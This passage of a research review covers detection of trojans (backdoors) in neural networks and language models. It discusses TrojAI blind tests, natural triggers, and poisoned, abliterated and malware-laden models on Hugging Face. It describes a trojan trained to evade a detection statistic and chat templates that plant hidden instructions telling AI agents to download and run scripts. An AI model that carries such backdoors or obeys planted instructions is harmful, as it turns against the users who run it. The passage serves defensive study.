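Recovering the exact trigger may not always be a sensible goal, however. Khilar argues that fine-tuning a model to respond to one phrase plausibly makes close variants work too, in which case no single string is the trigger. But this applies only to close variants, and most of the strings in the challenge did not resemble the planted phrase.

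For this reason, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage after the search for candidate triggers. They test each candidate with rephrased prompts that keep their meaning and with deliberate small changes, to try to tell real triggers from other strings with similar effects. They found this stage critical in experiments that included TrojAI's models.

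### How organisers' trojans differ from an attacker's

In some respects, TrojAI's trojans were harder to find than an attacker's might be. The organisers trained models from random weights when practical, so the teams had no shared starting weights to subtract. Some models had up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only in one place or one colour. An attacker who uploads a trojaned copy of a popular model may do none of this.

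In other respects the blind tests were easier, because the organisers finished the models before receiving the detectors, so no trojan was optimised against a particular detector. Khilar found that when an attacker added Khilar's own detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the detection method no longer named a trigger token first in any of the models. The trojan still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change.

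In the text-classification round of March 2021, some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned, and the organisers left the round out of their later analysis. Two teams had reported AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 on that round.

The tests probably differ most from ordinary use in providing labeled training models. A detector trained on hundreds of them may partly learn how one laboratory makes trojaned models, which would explain some of the failures between rounds. The organisers provided fewer over time, in some cases only one clean model and one trojaned one, but most people who download a model don't have even those two.

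### Are older methods obsolete for language models?

Two teams had perfect AUCs in the programme's language-model round of April 2024. When the organisers revised the round, BAIT had a perfect score again at the first attempt, without any adjustment. Reese and colleagues nonetheless conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

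That round had only 12 hidden models. If half of them were clean, a result with no false alarms would still be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%. The round was also fairly easy, because the triggers and payloads were fixed phrases that the models had learned so thoroughly that their outputs revealed them. When a prompt contained "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

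The other team with a perfect score, from SRI International, looked for this kind of memorisation. Its method compares how likely one piece of text is to follow another with how likely it is to appear in general. If "laboratory thermometer" has a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" but one in a million in general, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 13.7, far higher than for ordinary word pairs.

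The organisers then designed a payload without fixed wording, so BAIT would have no constant sentence to reconstruct. The model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to the question, often in words that were absent from its training data. An October 2024 round had 136 hidden instruction-following models for testing, but it is not among the 17 rounds in which the teams report acceptable results for trigger inversion.

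The evidence supports a narrower version of the final report's conclusion. The older searches, which optimise a trigger token by token, seem inadequate, as they did little better than guessing when Shen and colleagues compared them with BAIT. But methods published since the report avoid this search and can find triggers that are fixed phrases. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* found most trojans of this kind without a false alarm, and Khilar recovered a trigger token from every ordinary trojan in a set of small models.

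Neither of these was a blind test, because the researchers had made nearly all the models themselves. Zeng and colleagues' audits came closer, because the AI auditors had no information about the attack. GPT-6 Astra flagged most of the trojaned models and only one clean model, but all the trojans were of the same kind.

For triggers that are topics or situations, the evidence still mostly supports Reese and colleagues. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison with an imitation model can point an auditor to a suspicious topic, but it doesn't establish whether the model has a trojan.

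## What turns up in ordinary and published models

The organisers of the blind tests knew which models had trojans because they had planted them. Someone who downloads a model has no record of whether it contains a trojan, and even a cleanly trained model can react to triggers that nobody planted.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural trojans are trigger-like weaknesses that a model acquires from clean data in normal training. Reese and colleagues explain them using cows and grass. If nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a network can learn to treat the grass as evidence of a cow, and may then label a dog on a lawn "cow". An attacker who discovers such a weakness can exploit it without having had access to the model's training.

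They also give the example of aerial photographs, in which schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do. A model may therefore learn that a soccer field means a school. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on a base to make the model classify the base as a school.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers, for natural counterparts of 20 published trojan attacks. They found 315 natural trojans, at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard image network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels (0.9% of the picture) made the network give the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed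 the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65 of the 315 natural trojans. In a blind test, each clean model they flagged because of a natural trojan would have counted as a false alarm. Tao and colleagues attribute natural trojans mainly to the make-up of the training data. Retraining the models to resist the triggers removed the trojans the team had studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

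### Clean models in the TrojAI tests

Reese and colleagues investigated whether natural trojans caused false alarms in TrojAI. For each clean model in 12 rounds, they counted the teams whose best detector had judged it correctly. At least half the teams were wrong about 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7%. In nine of the rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%.

The misjudged clean models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models. In some rounds, many of them also shared a dataset. In one, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the analysis doesn't show that the misjudged models contained natural trojans. The detectors may just have performed poorly on an unfamiliar dataset.

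A more direct test used the traffic-sign models from the programme's last image-classification round. Many of their planted triggers were small polygons on the sign. Reese and colleagues optimised patches of similar size and position to fool each model, making five attempts on each. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trojan. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the attacker's chosen label.

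After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the rest worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise nearly always had a success rate below 10%, so covering part of the sign was not enough alone. Large patches in the background worked well on both clean and trojaned models, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign.

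Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. But Tao and colleagues' natural patch had a success rate above 80%, so that threshold doesn't separate natural from planted triggers in general. In the TrojAI test, the patches had to match the form of the planted triggers, and the models already had some protection against adversarial examples. A planted trigger could also fall below 80%. If an attacker were satisfied with 60%, the trigger would be no more reliable than some natural ones.

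Natural weaknesses can involve the conditions in which a picture was taken as well as objects in it. Reese and colleagues trained a network on satellite images of about 60 types of facility and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as cloud cover and time of day. For each facility type and condition they calculated

z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)],

where p and p′ are the error rates with and without the condition, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for all of these images together. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the researchers tried many time windows and reported the strongest result. The score doesn't give the size of the difference, however. Error rates of 50% and 40% in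 two groups of 10,000 images would produce a z of about 14, but the same rates in groups of 1,000 would produce only 4.5.

The programme's final report also has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but its experiments used deliberately poisoned models. Two versions of Gemma 2 were trained to react to the trigger words "thick" and "seriously", one word each. Each word received more attention in the model trained to react to it than in a clean model. The researchers had to know the trigger words to make this comparison, and they used only five prompts for each word. The "tomatoes" example is better evidence that natural trojans occur in text models, but it comes from a classifier, not a model that writes answers.

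### When a trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, without changing the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures were then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when someone added a hat to it.

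An attacker could have made such a dataset, but so could honest photographers who liked cats in hats. If both produced the same pictures and labels, training would produce the same models, and examining the data or weights could not reveal who made the dataset. Other natural triggers require no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to small photographs makes some classifiers more likely to label them "deer".

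Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, and an examiner may be unable to tell from the weights whether it was trojaned.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, existing defences avoid this problem by relying on one of four assumptions:

- Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal activity.
- The trigger has a certain size or shape, as Neural Cleanse assumes.
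- Poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean data.
- Every feature the model needs appears in more clean examples than the attacker can poison.

An attacker can design a trojan that violates any of the first three. The last is unrealistic for most real datasets, because models often need features that appear in only a few examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is then

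s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A feature is strong if one more training example containing it greatly improves a model's performance on examples with that feature. A rare dog breed can be a strong feature, but sky is not, because one more photograph containing it makes little difference. To measure the strength of a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues added a red square to 1% of a collection of small photographs and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the collection. Their practical detector uses a faster approximation to flag and remove the training examples that contain the strongest feature.

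One defence removes the strongest feature in the training data, on the assumption that it is the planted trigger. The reasoning is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so removing it doesn't show that there was an attack. The method also needs the training data, which most recipients of a model don't have.

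The argument that triggers are indistinguishable from features is most convincing for classifiers with simple triggers and payloads. Clean data could plausibly teach a model to associate hats with cats, but it is very unlikely to teach a model to check a digital signature, or to run a stranger's download command whenever a certain company's name appears in a file path. An examiner who managed to find either of those last two behaviours would have good evidence that someone had planted it.

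### A defect whoever caused it

A year before Khaddaj and colleagues, Tao and colleagues argued that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both equally well. They compare natural trojans to software vulnerabilities, which are often honest mistakes but still need fixing. Wang, Ding and colleagues also call both kinds severe threats in *Training with More Confidence* (2022). For example, if a small sticker reliably makes a road-sign classifier misread stop signs, the owner of a self-driving car should want to know, even if nobody planned it.

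This is a good reason to treat a strong natural trigger as a real finding. But Tao and colleagues found at least one natural trojan in each of the 56 models, so a buyer who rejected every model with one would have rejected them all. The buyer has to decide how small and how reliable a trigger must be to make a model unacceptable.

Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally can also affect how well a repair works. Wang, Ding and colleagues developed a training method that removes suspicious examples and resets the neurons most affected by them. On average, it cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of 54.83 for planted triggers, but only 1.75 for natural ones. With reductions of this size, a trigger that had always worked would still succeed about 2% of the time if it was planted and 57% if it was natural.

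Planted trojans and natural weaknesses may also differ in who can exploit them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, while the trojans they plant require a secret key. A customer who finds evidence of a deliberate trojan also has a reason to distrust the supplier's other models, although the supplier may have been a victim of poisoned data.

### What people have found in public models

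In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a public language model, to make it state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues write that this model, known as PoisonGPT, still performed normally on standard benchmarks. It was a proof of concept, so it isn't evidence that criminals were doing the same.

Hugging Face also hosts many models whose weights someone has openly changed. Harabor and colleagues report that more than 9,000 models there have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their makers changed the weights to remove the internal direction that leads a model to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a separate count of more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic"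 in July 2026.

Neither count is evidence that any of these models contains a trojan. But comparing an abliterated model with its original is less informative than usual, because the two already differ by the advertised change, which could hide a trojan.

Microsoft has also warned about models that act on a user's behalf. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

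### Malicious files with ordinary weights

Criminals have uploaded malicious model files, but they don't necessarily contain neural trojans. Microsoft treats malicious code in a model's files and a trojan in its weights as separate threats. A tool that finds one can easily miss the other.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were GGUF files, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. Two contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Security researchers also call such a program a trojan, but it is ordinary malware, unrelated to the network's weights.

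The other three models had malicious chat templates. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. From outside, this looks just like a neural trojan, with a trigger and a payload. An examiner could find the instruction by reading the template, but would find nothing wrong by analysing the weights. Düzgün's repair tool removes the malicious parts of such a file and leaves the weights unchanged.

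According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI website, all five repositories were disabled by 29 November. One of the files was still available from Ollama, another model download service, where its page showed 173 downloads. One of the two models with hidden Windows malware had "abliterated" in its name, so attackers are already using the demand for such models to spread ordinary malware.

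Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. TrendAI's *Exploiting trust in open source AI* cites a much higher rate from the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or at most one in 2,500. The two searches were for different things and at different times, so the rates do not show that the problem has declined. Neither is an estimate of how many models have trojans in their weights.

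### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed malicious trojan in the weights of a public model, and there may be no such case on record. But a lack of reports would be strong evidence that none exist only if people were likely to discover such trojans and publish what they found. Banerjee points out in an essay for a computing policy newsletter that the public never hears of the most successful sabotage operations. Victims don't want to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to publicize what they did.

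Neural trojans are easy to overlook because a victim may mistake their effects for ordinary errors. Even a victim who finds the trigger may be unable to show that someone planted it.

Suppose that 100 public models each contain a malicious trojan, and that each trojan has a 1% chance of leading to a published report. The chance of no reports is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each trojan had a 50% chance of leading to a report, the absence of reports would practically rule out 100 trojans. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably low because trojans are hard to detect.

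Malicious trojans in public weights could still be rare. An attacker who wants to control someone's computer can put ordinary malware in a model file, as Düzgün's examples show, without having to make a network behave reliably. Lack of skill is now a weaker explanation for such rarity, since Zeng and colleagues needed to edit fewer than ten neurons.

### How much one alarm is worth

In the earlier example of a model hub, most alarms were false because trojans were rare. The same calculation works for any detector. Let π be the share of models with a trojan, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The probability that a flagged model has a trojan is

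dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

Zeng and colleagues' best detector caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand had a trojan, only about one flag in 107 would be correct.

The alarm still raises the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to 0.93%, and a model that passes has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of containing one. But a hub could not reasonably delete a model or accuse its maker based on a probability below 1%.

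The result depends heavily on the share of models that are trojaned, which nobody knows. The next table varies that share and keeps the same detection and false positive rates.

| Share of models with a trojan | Probability that a flagged model has one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

About half of the models in the blind tests had trojans, so an alarm was far more likely to be correct there than on a hub. An examiner who already has a reason to suspect a model, such as a warning about its supplier, is closer to the top of the table. An alarm can then justify an investigation, even though the same alarm could easily be false on a model that nobody had reason to suspect.

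The false positive rate is also uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues had only 31 clean test models. If one model in a thousand had a trojan, one flag in 23 would be correct at a false positive rate of 2%, and one in 285 at a rate of 26%. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.09%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a researcher would need to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

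GPT-6 Astra, the more successful of the two AI auditors in the same study, flagged 83 of 114 edited models and one of 103 clean ones. At those rates, if one model in a thousand were trojaned, about one flag in 14 would be correct. Each audit could take up to two hours, so a hub with 3.27 million repositories might run the quick detector first. Even if every model were clean, that detector would flag about 317,000 of them, and auditing those for two hours each would take 72 years of computer time.

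A second detector helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If the hub acted only on models that both detectors had flagged, and each had the rates in the table and independent errors, the share of correct flags would rise from one in 107 to about one in 12. Natural trojans make this independence doubtful, because the same weakness in a clean model can mislead several methods. If two trigger searches both found the "tomatoes" weakness in the film-review classifier, their agreement would confirm that the word changes the model's answers, but not that anyone had planted it.
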